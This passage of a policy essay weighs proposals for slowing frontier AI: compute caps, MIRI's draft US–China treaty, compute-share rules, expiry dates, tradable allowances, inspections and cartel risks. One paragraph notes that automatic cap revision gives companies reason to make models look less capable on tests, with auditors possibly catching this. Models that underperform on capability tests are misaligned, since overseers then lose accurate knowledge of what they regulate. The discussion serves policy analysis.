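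In response to the fear of tyranny, MIRI accepts that officials could abuse the treaty's central control of chips and tracking of researchers. But it argues that without a treaty, if a company built and controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a reasonable argument against having no limits, but it doesn't justify giving two governments a veto over a $7,000 experiment.

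In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz replies more generally to people who oppose slowing down. He grants that some group would have to choose part of humanity's path, and that this is worrying, but concludes that people should work out the best way to do it. The AI Futures Project tries to do this by giving officials few choices. Its compute-share rule applies the same percentages to every company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. Bribing an official to ignore a violation would also leave clearer evidence than influencing a judgement about risk.

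But the rule would need a legal basis. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no American statute explicitly mentions compute shares, training runs or capability caps, and that Congress would take too long to pass one. Officials who are in a hurry and have no suitable statute may rely on another law, as the government did in June when it used export law against Anthropic.

### Who would gain

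The same percentage limits can still affect companies unequally. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them to improve its models, while a rival with 50,000 could use only 2,500. A frontier start-up with no product yet would be worse off, because it couldn't spend 70% of its compute on customers and would have to leave most of its chips idle. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a related worry about measures that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a few people. The compute-share rule would improve access by pushing companies to sell more of what they have, but it would also protect the companies that already have customers.

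It would be easier to suspect developers of forming a cartel if they wrote common limits for themselves. Many of the people involved have also asked for government help. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories of the July letter on pacing AI included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Pachocki decided to publish OpenAI's scores even though he says this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Competitors who know one another's positions also find it easier to police an agreement, whether its purpose is safety or profit.

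Pachocki thinks slower development could cause more than commercial losses. In his September essay, he wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers break in. He added that most progress on alignment, getting AI to do the right thing by human standards, had come together with general progress in AI. A limit could therefore delay some of the discoveries needed to lift it safely.

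### Changing the design

An expiry date would make supporters justify a limit again, say every five years. The AI Futures Project warns that this can leave "dry tinder", because chips would accumulate during the limit as people kept paying to run existing models. Suppose the largest affordable training run uses 10²⁶ operations when a cap of 10²⁴ begins, and that this amount doubles every year. If the cap lapsed after five years, a developer could immediately train a model with 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 3,000 times the cap. The group's international plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this danger. A gentler remedy would be to raise the cap in steps before it expired, with time to test the models at each step.

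Tradable allowances could give an authority some of the knowledge it lacks. If companies could buy and sell the right to use compute for research, the price would show what they expected to gain from having more. But one developer could buy ten allowances of 10²⁴ operations and use them for a single run of 10²⁵. To prevent this, the authority would have to keep a ceiling on each run, and it would then learn little from the price about the value of the larger models it had banned. Trading suits the compute-share rule better, since companies could trade parts of their 5%. Auctioning the allowances would avoid repeating the windfall that companies received from America's free CFC allowances.

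Allowing more small-scale research under the draft treaty would preserve more trial and error but make the cap less durable. The treaty leaves runs below 10²² operations unsupervised. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At ten times a year, it would take two years. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent such efficiency gains.

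A cap that fell automatically as algorithms improved would last longer. Under the draft treaty, the director can change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Suppose a change is worth +1, and each government's estimate has the same bell-curve error as in the unilateralist's curse. Then at least one government will wrongly block the change 29% of the time. If the blocked change would have lowered the cap, the cap will allow more and more capable models as algorithms improve. Automatic revision avoids the vetoes, but it leaves developers less certain what they may build and gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by training the models further on the test tasks.

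Several independent verifiers make cheating harder. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks. If one inspectorate has a 70% chance of catching a violation, two that work independently have a 91% chance. But if each objects to 5% of lawful projects and either can stop a project alone, together they will stop nearly 10%. It would be better to let any inspectorate raise an alarm but to require a second opinion before a project is stopped, though that would slow the response to a real danger.

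The verifiers would also see many secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside leading companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code. This wouldn't require new technology, and inspectors could concentrate on the jobs using the most compute. But each country's companies would be showing their methods to the other country's officials. The AI Futures Project's international plan goes further and would make all AI research public. This would make cheating easier to spot, but countries outside the agreement could copy the research.

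Finally, a limit could wait for a defined event. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* discusses such tripwires and argues that the measure should fit the source of the risk. The AI Futures Project proposes starting aggressive limits around the point when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, companies could keep experimenting, and the authority could learn from the results.

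That trigger is hard to use in a law, because companies are unlikely to announce which they would choose. It may also come too late. In the group's example, AI that can fully automate coding comes only a year and a half before AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and the group's verification technology would take about that long to develop. MIRI adds that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection.

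Governments could start inspections well before they impose limits. They would learn where the chips are and practise checking them while companies could still train larger models. IFP, an American think tank, also supports some preparation, although it calls "pacing" a vague term and thinks nobody should slow AI lightly. It supports preparation partly because an unprepared government might react to public anger with crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

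This combination leaves other conflicts unsolved. More open research helps outsiders notice a bad limit, but it also speeds up the progress that makes a compute cap obsolete, so the automatic cuts would have to be larger. An expiry date protects people from a permanent mistake, but each government may hoard chips in case the other refuses to renew. If a treaty between rivals can include only one of these protections, an expiry date with a stepped increase looks more valuable than freedom for small-scale research. It limits every kind of mistake, including unforeseen ones, but only if the cap remains effective for the few years until it expires.

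### A deal between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their governments already have a hotline for AI incidents. A joint limit on chips or training would require much more of them. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to take longer to set up than domestic rules, partly because the two countries would find it hard to agree on outside auditors.

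MIRI itself says the political will for its treaty doesn't exist. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international limits, but says political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

A deal that bound only the United States and China would escape some of the economists' objections. Europe, India and everyone else could still set their own rules, and people could compare the results. The deal would also differ from a usual cartel, because American and Chinese companies would hold back while foreign competitors caught up. It would also be temporary. MIRI estimates that if both countries stopped, the next developer would reach their level in a couple of years, compared with about six months if the United States stopped alone.

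To make the limit last, America and China would have to restrain other countries, which makes the cartel objection much stronger. Under the draft treaty, only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join, and eventually take other steps to disrupt their projects. A French or Indian laboratory would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs, and the treaty's officials would share information about those runs with both governments. The American and Chinese vetoes protect the two countries from each other, but would not protect a third country that both wanted to hold back.

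MIRI's reason for such strict enforcement is that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If that is right, letting a country opt out would defeat the treaty's purpose. But a cartel would want the same enforcement, so the way the treaty treats its founders is better evidence of its purpose. The draft does restrict them, because it forbids anyone to give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training. American and Chinese companies therefore couldn't keep improving their large models freely. They could still run those models on all the chips they own, and they could still use better prompting, which doesn't count as training.

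In return, MIRI suggests offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which resembles the help that persuaded poorer countries to give up CFCs. But the council that controls the treaty would begin with only two members, who could invite other countries to join discussions without a vote. Even Taiwan, where a single company makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips according to the United Nations, would accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for nuclear materials. The council could admit more members later if its existing members agreed. A country that wants a vote should therefore ask for one before it gives up control of its chips.
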